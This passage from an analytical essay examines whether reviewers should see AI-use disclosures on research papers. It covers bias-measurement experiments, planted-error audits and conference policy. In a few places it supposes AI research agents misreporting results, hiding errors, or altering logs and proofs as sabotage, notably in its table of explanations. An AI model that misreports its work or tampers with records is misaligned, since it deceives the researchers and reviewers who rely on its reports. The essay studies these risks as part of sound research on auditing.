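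Here *m* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done, but the city assigns judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released nearly everyone, the researchers could estimate *m* directly from that judge's cases. No judge is that lenient, so they extrapolated from the most lenient ones. On their most cautious estimate, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

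These 4.2 points include accurate statistical discrimination, so they are not a measure of prejudice. The researchers included it on purpose because judges are not allowed to treat the races differently, even where race predicts misconduct. To look for causes, they built another model that separates how willing a judge is to release people from how well she can tell who is risky. With it, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They also stress that differences in risk may come from discrimination elsewhere, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods.

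### Why correct papers are not enough

Researchers who study reviewers can verify papers before the experiment starts. They could then take papers known to be correct, put an AI label on half of the copies, and attribute any gap in ratings to prejudice, because a correct paper doesn't deserve a lower rating for carrying an AI label.

But the reviewers don't know the papers are correct. In the earlier example, an unprejudiced reviewer gave a human paper that had passed review a 0.82 chance of being sound and an AI paper a 0.57 chance. She gave the same 0.57 to all 320 of the sound AI papers because she couldn't tell them from the rest. An experimenter who looked only at sound papers would still find a gap of 25 percentage points and would wrongly attribute all of it to prejudice.

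The reviewers therefore have to see the proof themselves. If they accept it, doubts about correctness should no longer affect their ratings, and any remaining gap between the labelled and blind ratings comes from prejudice or some other reason unrelated to correctness.

The experiment needs strong evidence of each paper's quality, because weak evidence can widen the gap between human and AI papers. Escudé and colleagues show a similar effect in pay, where extra information about workers can widen a gap between equally skilled groups when employers misjudge one of them. A reviewer who thinks that 70% of human papers and 10% of AI papers are sound starts with a gap of 60 percentage points. If she learns that one of each has passed ordinary review, with the pass rates used earlier, her gap grows to 64 points, because the news raises her confidence in the human paper slightly more.

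For a theorem, a Lean proof with a vetted formal statement comes close to what the experiment needs. An empirical paper would need a report from an independent team that had rerun the code, read the logs of every run and repeated the main experiment on new data. Even that leaves some doubt, so researchers should ask reviewers how likely they now think the main claim is to be true. If the answers average 98% under both labels, doubt about correctness can't explain much of any remaining gap in ratings.

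Some reviewers will still doubt the AI paper. Dropping them from the analysis would be a mistake, because they are probably the reviewers who think worst of AI. Without them, the AI group would be unusually favourable to AI, and the gap would look too small.

### Eight researchers and 36 planted errors

The experiment also needs flawed papers, to test whether a label helps reviewers find mistakes. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had an AI write up their research system's attempt to predict how mutations affect proteins. They asked language models to suggest ways of misreporting the results, discarded the obvious errors, the duplicates and those that nobody could find in the time available, and inserted the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

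Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find mistakes. Four, chosen at random, got the paper and the code. The other four also got the system's stored records of its work and an "audit agent", an AI that answers questions about those records and checks claims against them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
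| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second group found 14 times as many planted errors, but the study can't show why. Queen and colleagues didn't let the first group use AI tools, so the advantage could come from the records, from having an AI to help, or from both. They also found that AI auditors working alone did far better with the records than without them, which suggests that the records themselves help. The groups were also tiny, with four people in each. Even if everyone with an audit agent had beaten everyone without one, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.029 (2 of the 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, counting both directions).

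Planted errors can be too hard to find. Three of the four people who had only the paper and the code found none in an hour. If almost nobody can find the errors, reviewers will treat flawed and sound papers alike, and the experiment can't show whether a label helps them tell the two apart. Researchers should first test their errors on a few blind reviewers and keep the ones that perhaps a third to two thirds of them find, along with a few harder ones.

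The sound papers need the same care. Most of the reported problems matched none of the planted errors, but some of these could have been real mistakes by the AI. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that when the author read an AI auditor's complaints about supposedly clean reports and data, some were right. An experimenter who counts such complaints as false alarms will underrate the most careful reviewers.

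### The conditions and what they should show

Combining the two studies gives four things to vary:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Paper | Sound, or the same paper with planted errors |
| Label | AI, human or none |
| Material | The paper alone, or with code and logs |
| Proof of correctness | Shown or not shown |

That makes 24 combinations, but a flawed paper can't have a valid proof of correctness, so 18 remain. Each reviewer would estimate the chance that the main claim is true, rate how important it would be if true, give the paper an overall score, and say whether a journal should publish it. The researchers would also record how each reviewer searched and what she found.

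The six explanations for a lower rating make different predictions about the gap for a sound paper:

| Explanation | If reviewers see a proof | If they get code and logs instead | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | The gap stays | The gap stays | It stays even when a person vouches for the paper |
| Accurate belief about errors | It nearly disappears | It usually shrinks | Reviewers' stated error rates match audits |
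| Outdated belief about errors | It nearly disappears | It usually shrinks | Stated error rates for AI are too high |
| Harder search | Any part due to minor flaws may stay | It may grow, since there is more to search | Longer reading and more real flaws found |
| No accountable author | It stays | It stays | It disappears when a person vouches for the paper |
| Fear of sabotage | It disappears if the AI had no hand in the proof | It shrinks little if the AI could have altered the logs | It is larger for AI safety research |

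Even when reviewers see a proof, prejudice and the wish for an accountable author can both still lower their ratings of a paper labelled as AI work. To separate the two, half of these reviewers could also read that a named person has checked the paper and will answer for it. Neither the proof nor this assurance would remove a belief that AI results tend to be unimportant, so the review form needs a separate question about importance.

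More than one cause can affect a group of reviewers, or a single reviewer. If a proof reduces the gap from 1 point to 0.4, doubts about correctness probably explain most of the original gap and something else explains the rest. The proof can't show whether those doubts were reasonable.

### Asking reviewers what they believe

To find out whether the doubts were reasonable, researchers have to ask reviewers what they believe about AI papers and compare the answers with the facts. Bohren and colleagues did this in their hiring experiment, where employers earned a cent for each question a worker answered correctly. One cent in a wage offer therefore corresponds to one correct answer, so the gap in offers can be divided directly into three parts:

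- accurate belief: the real difference between the groups
- mistaken belief: the difference employers expected, minus the real one
- remainder: the gap in offers, minus the difference employers expected

The employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans and expected them to answer 2.72 more questions correctly. The Indians actually answered 0.65 fewer correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

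Ratings are in points, not money, so the experiment on papers needs a rate for converting confidence into points. Researchers can estimate it from the human-labelled papers. Suppose that showing reviewers a proof raises their average confidence in those papers from 82% to 99% and their average rating by 0.68 points. Then 25 percentage points of confidence correspond to one rating point, the rate assumed in earlier examples.

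Suppose also that blind reviewers take a paper for human work and that the AI label lowers its rating by 1 point. Asked how many papers out of 100 contain an error serious enough to overturn the main result, the reviewers answer 30 for human papers and 50 for AI papers. An audit finds 30 and 40. If reading a paper is as informative as ordinary review was in the earlier example, Bayes' rule turns these rates into the confidence a reviewer should have in a paper that reads well:

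| | Share sound before reading | Chance of being sound after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers, belief and audit | 70% | 82% |
| AI papers, according to the audit | 60% | 75% |
| AI papers, as the reviewers believe | 50% | 67% |

The true rates justify a drop of 7 percentage points, or about 0.3 rating points. The reviewers' mistake adds another 8, which is also about 0.3 points. That leaves 0.4 points that no belief about errors accounts for. Set beside the hiring experiment, the split looks like this:

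| Gap | Size | Accurate belief | Mistaken belief | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to Indians above offers to Americans | 2.14 cents | −0.65 | +3.37 | −0.58 |
| Offers to men above offers to women | 1.05 cents | +3.32 | −1.43 | −0.84 |
| Blind rating above AI-labelled rating (invented) | 1.0 point | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The remainder depends on reviewers reporting their beliefs accurately. If they told the researchers that 50 AI papers in 100 are faulty but believed that 60 are, their beliefs would explain the whole one-point gap. The proof condition gives a second estimate that doesn't rely on what reviewers say. If the gap in that condition is also about 0.4 points, the split is probably right. If it is near zero, reviewers probably understated their doubts.

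People may also invent beliefs to justify what they just did. A reviewer who marked an AI paper down out of dislike could tell the researchers afterwards that such papers are usually wrong. Bohren and colleagues asked about beliefs after the hiring task, so they offered half of the employers a large bonus for accurate answers. The bonus made almost no difference to the answers, which suggests that the employers reported what they really believed. In a study of reviewers, researchers could ask about beliefs some weeks before the reviews, or ask other people from the same field.

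A sincere belief can also rest on dislike. To test for this, Bohren and colleagues told the employers how each group had really scored and asked for ten more offers. The advantage for Indians fell from 2.14 cents to about 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because the real difference in scores was larger than employers had thought. Both changes were in the direction the real scores implied, as one would expect if employers were merely misinformed. Employers whose low opinion of a group rests on dislike should be less likely to change their offers. However, the researchers didn't ask about beliefs a second time, and some employers may have changed their offers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

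Reviewers could get the same treatment by reading the audited error rates before they rate a second batch of papers. The audits described earlier examined only AI papers, so someone would first have to audit human papers the same way.

#### When beliefs are hard to ask about

Bohren and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require anyone to state a belief. Researchers show some reviewers one report on a paper by an earlier blind reviewer, and others several such reports. As reports accumulate, a reviewer's prior opinion of AI papers should count for less, but her dislike of them should not. In a simplified form of their model, a reviewer accepts a paper if its average report score reaches this bar:

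bar = own standard + (*k* ÷ number of reports) × (own standard − believed average for such papers)

The constant *k* is the weight of the reviewer's prior opinion relative to one report. Suppose *k* is 1 and two reviewers both accept human papers at an average score of 5. With one report on an AI paper, both require a 6. The first reviewer keeps her standard of 5 but believes AI papers average 4. The second believes AI papers average 5, like human papers, but has raised her standard to 5.5 because she dislikes them. With four reports, the first requires an average of 5.25 and the second about 5.63. As the number of reports grows, the required averages approach 5 and 5.5.

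This works only if the extra information is of the same kind. Adding code and logs to a paper doesn't qualify, because a reviewer may reasonably think that an AI's logs reveal less than a person's. Using several reports on the same PDF has a weakness too, because every reader is likely to miss the same hidden errors. Ten favourable reports are therefore little better than one as evidence that the paper has no such errors.

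### Judging better or just rejecting more

A label can make reviewers reject more flawed papers either by helping them tell flawed papers from sound ones or by making them more willing to reject any paper. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two effects. In this theory, a reviewer forms an impression of how flawed each paper is and rejects the paper if that impression is bad enough. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how different flawed and sound papers look to her. Her criterion is how bad the impression has to be for her to reject a paper.

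*d*′ = *z*(share of flawed papers rejected) − *z*(share of sound papers rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Three invented groups show the difference:

| Reviewers | Flawed papers rejected | Sound papers rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |
| AI label, stricter | 75% | 46% | 0.8 |
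| AI label, more discerning | 75% | 30% | 1.2 |

Both labelled groups catch three quarters of the flawed papers, but the stricter group also rejects far more of the sound ones. The more discerning group has learned something from the label, perhaps where to look for flaws.

Reviewers can be stricter with AI-labelled papers without being prejudiced. If AI papers are flawed more often than human ones, a reviewer should reject them on weaker signs of a flaw. Suppose 70% of human papers are sound and the blind group's threshold suits them. The stricter group's threshold would then be exactly right if 63% of AI papers were sound. The theory shows whether the label changed reviewers' judgement or their threshold, but we need the audited rates of sound papers to tell whether a changed threshold was justified.

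Results can reverse when researchers ignore the threshold for rejection. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, two AI models each read the same programs eight times. When only complaints serious enough to block a program counted, the first model caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and the second about 4%, though the second also blocked far fewer correct ones (3.3%, against 16.0%). When complaints of any kind counted, the first model caught 34.5% and the second 59.1%. The second model had detected many of the faults but rated them too minor to block a program.

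A single accuracy score can also mix how well a judge detects errors with how readily it alleges them. Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors 50 claims, 25 of them altered, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of altered claims caught with the share of accusations that were right. Their strongest auditor scored 0.97 with the system's records and 0.27 with the report alone, but an auditor that called every claim altered would have scored 0.67. The auditors could also answer "uncertain", which counted as no accusation, so the 0.27 may partly reflect a proper reluctance to accuse without evidence.

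### How many ratings it would take

Reviewers disagree a great deal, so the experiment has to be large. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and researchers want to detect a label gap of 0.3 points. For the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real gap, the standard formula gives:

ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.3² = 392

Each group therefore needs about 400 independent ratings. Ratings by the same person aren't independent, because some reviewers are harsh about everything. If each reviewer rates four papers, all under the same label, and any two of her ratings correlate at 0.2, the number of ratings needed rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs about 630 ratings from 157 reviewers.

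Researchers need fewer ratings if every paper appears equally often under each label and every reviewer rates some papers under each label. Differences in quality between papers and in harshness between reviewers then cancel out. If these differences account for half of the variation in ratings, about 200 ratings per group are enough. However, a reviewer who sees both labels may guess what the experiment is about and take care to look fair.

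Adding reviewers can't make up for using only a few papers, because the label may lower some papers' ratings more than others'. If its effect varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that variation alone gives an experiment with 10 papers a margin of error of about 0.3 points, however many people review them. With 50 papers, it is about 0.14 points. Bohren and colleagues had the same problem with workers and employers, and allowed for variation in both when they calculated their margins of error.

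Testing whether a proof shrinks the gap is the most important comparison, and it also needs the most ratings because researchers have to compare two gaps, each with its own noise. Detecting a change of 0.3 points takes about 784 independent ratings in each of four groups, or 3,136 altogether. The experiment with a Nobel laureate's manuscript needed 3,299 invitations to produce 534 reports. Most research teams could not run a full version with all 18 conditions. A sensible first study would use short papers, perhaps theorems with a page of explanation, and compare only the AI label with no label, each with and without a proof. Later studies could add flawed papers and logs.

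### Labels that are true

The easiest way to run the experiment is to put a false AI label on human papers. Leysen and colleagues attached invented statements to real submissions, but their reviewers were AI systems. Doing this with human reviewers would deceive them, and those who found out might distrust the next study or the conference that took part.

A false label also distorts the result. A reviewer's belief about AI papers may be accurate for papers that an AI wrote. If the experimenters attach the label to careful human work, she will apply that belief to a paper it doesn't describe and rate the paper too low, a mistake the experimenters caused. She may also notice that the paper doesn't read like AI work and stop believing the label.

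Using real AI papers and withholding the label from some reviewers avoids both problems. It measures how much the label changes the ratings of AI papers, and a parallel set of human papers can show what a true human label does. Papers known to be written without AI may be hard to find. He and Bu, whom Leysen and colleagues cite, estimated that in early 2025 only about one journal paper disclosed its AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. The experimenters would probably need papers from before ChatGPT, or papers whose authors worked under observation.

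Researchers can also vary how likely reviewers think it is that an AI wrote a paper, without telling them anything false. They could place the same paper in two sets, one with nine AI-written papers out of ten and one with one out of ten, and tell each reviewer only about the set she received. The contrast is weaker than between a paper known to be by an AI and one known to be by a human, because the chance of an AI author changes by 80 percentage points instead of 100. If the effect shrinks in proportion, each group needs about 610 ratings instead of 392.

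A third approach replaces the label with a neutral one. Bohren and colleagues describe a method by Coffman, Exley and Niederle, who compared how people evaluate the same groups of workers under a label that carries stereotypes, such as gender, and under one that doesn't, such as month of birth. In a study of papers, researchers could tell all reviewers that a paper comes from "group A", in which an audit found serious errors in 40% of papers, and tell half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the papers in that group. All reviewers would know the same error rate, so if those told about the AI still gave lower ratings, a belief about that rate is unlikely to be the reason, provided they trust the audit. They may still be prejudiced, want an accountable author, or fear errors that an AI could have hidden from the auditors.

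## Whether reviewers should see the AI-use statement

Conferences can't wait for such an experiment, because they already have to decide who reads authors' accounts of how they used AI. ICLR hides the authors' names from reviewers but shows them the AI-use statement.

### ICLR's rules

For the 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. Each paper still needed a human author who could be held accountable for it, even if a model had produced all the research. Authors who broke the rules risked a desk rejection, where the organisers reject a paper without weighing its merits.

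Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used a language model to find and classify the AI-use statements in all 19,525 submissions. About 64% of the papers had one. Of these statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned creating or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Word for word, 95 papers had the same statement that AI had only polished the writing. It may have been true of all 95, but a reviewer can't learn much from a stock paragraph.

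ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to report AI use for tasks including refining hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, helping with proofs, interpreting results and translation. It only recommends disclosure for other tasks, such as improving readability or editing code. The boundary is unclear, since implementing a method usually means writing code. In the sample statement, authors also list the reportable tasks for which they did not use AI, explain how they checked the AI's work, and take responsibility for the content. A serious falsehood produced by an AI model can lead to desk rejection, but the policy names no penalty for omitting the statement.

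Authors reported more AI use under the new rule. Of the 160 statements from 2027 that Leysen and colleagues read, 61 mentioned only help with writing and similar tasks, 37 mentioned nothing beyond help with code, 37 described help with the research itself, and 24 described agents. The list of tasks may have prompted fuller answers, or authors may have used AI for more of their work than a year earlier.

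In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to describe a model's role in their method only if that role was important. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) compared the policies of ten publishers and conferences. The publisher Wiley has authors disclose AI use in the cover letter, which only editors read. In 2025, AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, banned text generated by language models, except as experimental data.

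Only Wiley tells authors that using AI is not grounds for rejection, and it doesn't repeat this in its instructions to reviewers. None of the ten explains to reviewers how to interpret a disclosure. ICLR's 2026 guide told reviewers whom to alert if they suspected hidden AI use, but not what to do when authors disclosed it.

### Arguments for hiding the statement

Leysen and colleagues suggest hiding the AI-use statement from AI reviewers for two reasons. A reviewer who never sees the statement can mark a paper down only for faults in the paper itself, and authors don't lose points for describing their AI use honestly.

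Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing AI translation may reveal that authors are not native English speakers, which could expose them to a prejudice that predates AI. They suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review. ICLR's 2027 rule instead requires authors to report translation in the paper that reviewers read.

Authors who worry about their reputation have a reason to play down what the AI did even if reviewers can't see the statement. ICLR will reveal author names for all submissions, including rejected ones, after its decisions in December, and anyone can then connect a statement with a name.

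Li would keep the statement visible but tell reviewers not to lower a score because of it unless they can name a specific concern about the work. That would stop a reviewer from taking off a point out of dislike, but it would also stop her from acting on a well-founded belief about hidden errors, because she can't name an error she can't see.

### Arguments for showing it

If AI agents' papers contain more hidden errors, a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI-use statement will trust them too much. Reading more closely may not help, since Luo and colleagues' auditor could hardly detect such errors from the paper alone.

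The statement can also help a reviewer decide what to check. She might look for discarded runs if an AI agent ran the experiments, but spend the time elsewhere if AI only corrected the grammar. She needs material to check, though, and ICLR encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. Reviewers don't have to examine the code even when they get it.

Some AI use can't be hidden from reviewers. If a paper uses a language model to label its data, reviewers have to know this to judge the method.

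### Better decisions and weaker incentives

A reviewer who makes good use of information about a paper's source can still do harm if authors respond by working less carefully. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, study an evaluator who chooses in advance between informed review, in which she knows each author's ability, and blind review, in which she doesn't. An ideal acceptance standard would both select good projects and encourage good work, but she can't commit to a standard. Under informed review, the one she applies varies too much with ability and is too strict for low-ability authors.

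An invented example shows why this weakens incentives. An editor receives 100 papers from strong authors, of which 80 are good, and 100 from weak authors, of which 20 are good. Reviewers recommend 80% of the good papers and 40% of the bad ones, and the editor accepts any paper that is more likely to be good than bad.

If she knows who the authors are, she accepts every paper by a strong author, because even without a recommendation it has a 0.57 chance of being good. She rejects every paper by a weak author, because even with a recommendation the chance is only 0.33. If she doesn't know who the authors are, she accepts the papers reviewers recommend.

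Suppose an author can make any paper 10 percentage points more likely to be good by spending three extra hours checking it, and that an acceptance is worth 100 hours of work to the author. If the editor knows who the authors are, checking doesn't change her decision, so no author does it. If she doesn't know, checking raises the chance of acceptance by 4 percentage points. That is worth four hours of work, more than the three it takes, so every author checks.

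| | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor knows the authors, nobody checks | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Blind review, if nobody checked | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Blind review, everyone checks | 96 | 32 | 64 |

With the same set of papers, the editor does better when she knows who wrote them (60 against 40). Blind review is better only because it makes authors improve their papers. If an acceptance were worth 50 hours to an author, the extra checking would take three hours and bring a benefit worth two, so nobody would do it and informed review would be better. The same would happen if reviewers recommended only 60% of the good papers, because improving a paper would then raise its chance of acceptance by less.

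An AI label could have the same effect as low ability if reviewers distrust it so much that they reject a labelled paper however carefully it was checked. An editor could promise to ignore the label, as Wiley promises its authors, but hiding it from her would remove any temptation to use it when a paper is doubtful.

The comparison is imperfect because authors can choose to do the experiments themselves but can't easily change their ability. If agents are less reliable, a penalty that pushes authors to do more of the work themselves could improve research. But authors can also avoid the penalty by continuing to use the agent without disclosing it.

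### When it pays to stay silent

Many authors do appear not to disclose their use of AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with writing. The disclosure rate was rising. For early 2025, they estimated one disclosure per 40 AI-assisted papers by dividing the estimated share of AI content by the disclosure rate.

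The ratio overstates how many authors broke a rule. Some journals don't require authors to report grammar checks, and a few collect disclosures in a cover letter or an online form, where He and Bu couldn't see them. Their method estimates AI text across large groups of papers, and can count formulaic prose or non-native speakers' writing as AI text. But journals' policies seem to have had little effect. About 70% of the journals had one, and AI use grew as fast there as in the rest.

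Li cites a survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite another 2025 survey, which found that some researchers don't disclose because they consider their AI use appropriate or normal. Fear of a lower score is therefore only one possible reason for not disclosing, but it is the one a conference can most directly change.

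An author who cares only about publishing will hide her AI use when:

fall in acceptance chance from disclosing > chance of being caught × (acceptance chance if silent + further sanction)

Suppose a half-point penalty for disclosing AI use would lower an author's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, from 30% to 25%. If the only sanction for hiding it is rejection of the paper, she does better by hiding it unless her chance of being caught is above 17% (0.05 ÷ 0.30). If a ban would also lose her one paper that a conference would otherwise have accepted, that threshold falls to about 4% (0.05 ÷ 1.30).

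In 2026, ICLR probably had little chance of catching a careful author who hid AI use. It threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but because detection software makes mistakes, it acted only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. ICLR later reported that it had relied largely on invented references to enforce the policy against authors, and had rejected every paper with a confirmed one. Disclosing AI use would not have saved those papers, so the penalty gave authors hardly any reason to disclose, though it did encourage them to check their references.

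Conferences can punish people on a large scale when they have evidence. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another machine learning conference, rejected 497 papers because of reviewers who had broken its rules on using AI for reviews. The rejections didn't depend on the use of AI in the papers themselves.

Stricter enforcement of disclosure isn't always better. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models content platforms such as YouTube, where viewers discount labelled AI content and creators may hide their use of AI. In the model, as AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to no enforcement, partly because the discount starts to suppress good content. Accuracy matters more for a journal than for a video platform, so a journal may have reason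 to keep enforcing disclosure for longer.

### What the label means when only some authors are honest

If only some authors disclose AI use, the labelled papers no longer represent AI research in general. Suppose agents ran the experiments for 1,000 papers. Careful authors supervised 500 of them, and 80% of those are sound. Careless authors supervised the other 500, and 40% of those are sound. Another 1,000 papers are human work, and 70% of those are sound.

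| Authors of agents' papers who disclose | Labelled papers that are sound | Unlabelled papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
| 100 careful, 300 careless | 50% | 69% |
| 300 careful, 100 careless | 70% | 64% |

If careful authors are more likely to hide their AI use, perhaps because they leave fewer traces, the gap in reliability between labelled and unlabelled papers grows from 10 percentage points to 19. But if the authors who check their work are also the ones who follow the rules, labelled papers are more reliable, and reviewers who mark them down judge less accurately.

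In all three cases, an audit of agents' papers in general would find that 60% are sound. To learn what the label indicates about a submission's soundness, a conference has to audit both labelled and unlabelled papers from its own submissions. It has to repeat the audit when it changes its penalties, because the penalties affect who discloses AI use.

### Four procedures

A conference can require a statement and still choose who reads it and when:

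| Procedure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it until the decision | No reviewer can penalise disclosure | Nobody uses it to look for hidden errors |
| Show it to reviewers | Reviewers can adjust their confidence and their search | They can also act on dislike or outdated beliefs, and authors have a reason to hide AI use |
| Show it only to the editor | Reviewers judge the content, and someone can still order checks | One prejudiced editor can affect many papers |
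| Collect a blind score, then show it | The conference can see what the statement changed | Reviewers may stick to their first score or guess the source |

Showing the statement only to the editor works best if she reads it after the reviews arrive. A journal editor usually decides first whether to send a paper to reviewers. If the cover letter mentions an AI agent, she could reject the paper at that stage, and there would be no blind score to compare with her decision.

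If reviewers score a paper before they see its AI-use statement, the editor can see how the statement changes their scores. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 6, then reads that an AI agent ran the experiments and lowers her score to 4. The review form asks her why. If she went back to the code and found that the program had trained on its test data, the editor should use the new score. If she writes only that she doesn't trust AI, the editor can keep the 6 and have someone check the experiments.

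The changes in scores would also be useful for research, but reviewers sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them to reconsider. The conference should therefore ask a randomly chosen group to reconsider before they see the statement. If scores fall by 0.1 points in that group and by 0.4 among reviewers who have seen the statement, it accounts for about 0.3 points of the drop.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* already requires a reviewer who uses a language model to also submit the assessment she wrote herself. A form with two scores would not be a large change, but ICLR would have to move the AI-use section out of the PDF that reviewers receive.

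### Checks instead of deductions

The editor can also use the statement to decide which papers need checking. Suppose a conference is about to accept 1,000 papers, and agents ran the experiments in 150 of them, the same share as in the sample from ICLR 2027. Suppose also that 30% of those 150 papers and 10% of the others have serious errors. The conference can check the code and logs of only 100 papers, and a check finds 80% of serious errors.

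Checking 100 papers picked at random will find about 10 errors, while checking 100 agents' papers will find 24. Taking points off all 150 agents' papers would find no errors, and would lower the scores of the 105 that have no serious error.

Checking only labelled papers would give authors a new reason to hide AI use, because those who disclose it would have to prepare their code and logs for inspection. The conference could instead check 80 agents' papers and 20 others chosen at random. It would still find about 21 errors, and no author could be sure of avoiding a check by staying silent. Over several years, the results would also show how often each kind of paper is wrong. References take little enough work to check that the conference could check them in every paper, whether or not its authors disclose AI use.

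A paper should also get credit for passing the check. If no sound paper fails the check, an agent's paper that passes has about an 8% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 10% for an unchecked paper without the label. An editor who still ranks the agent's paper lower can't justify that by the risk of serious errors.
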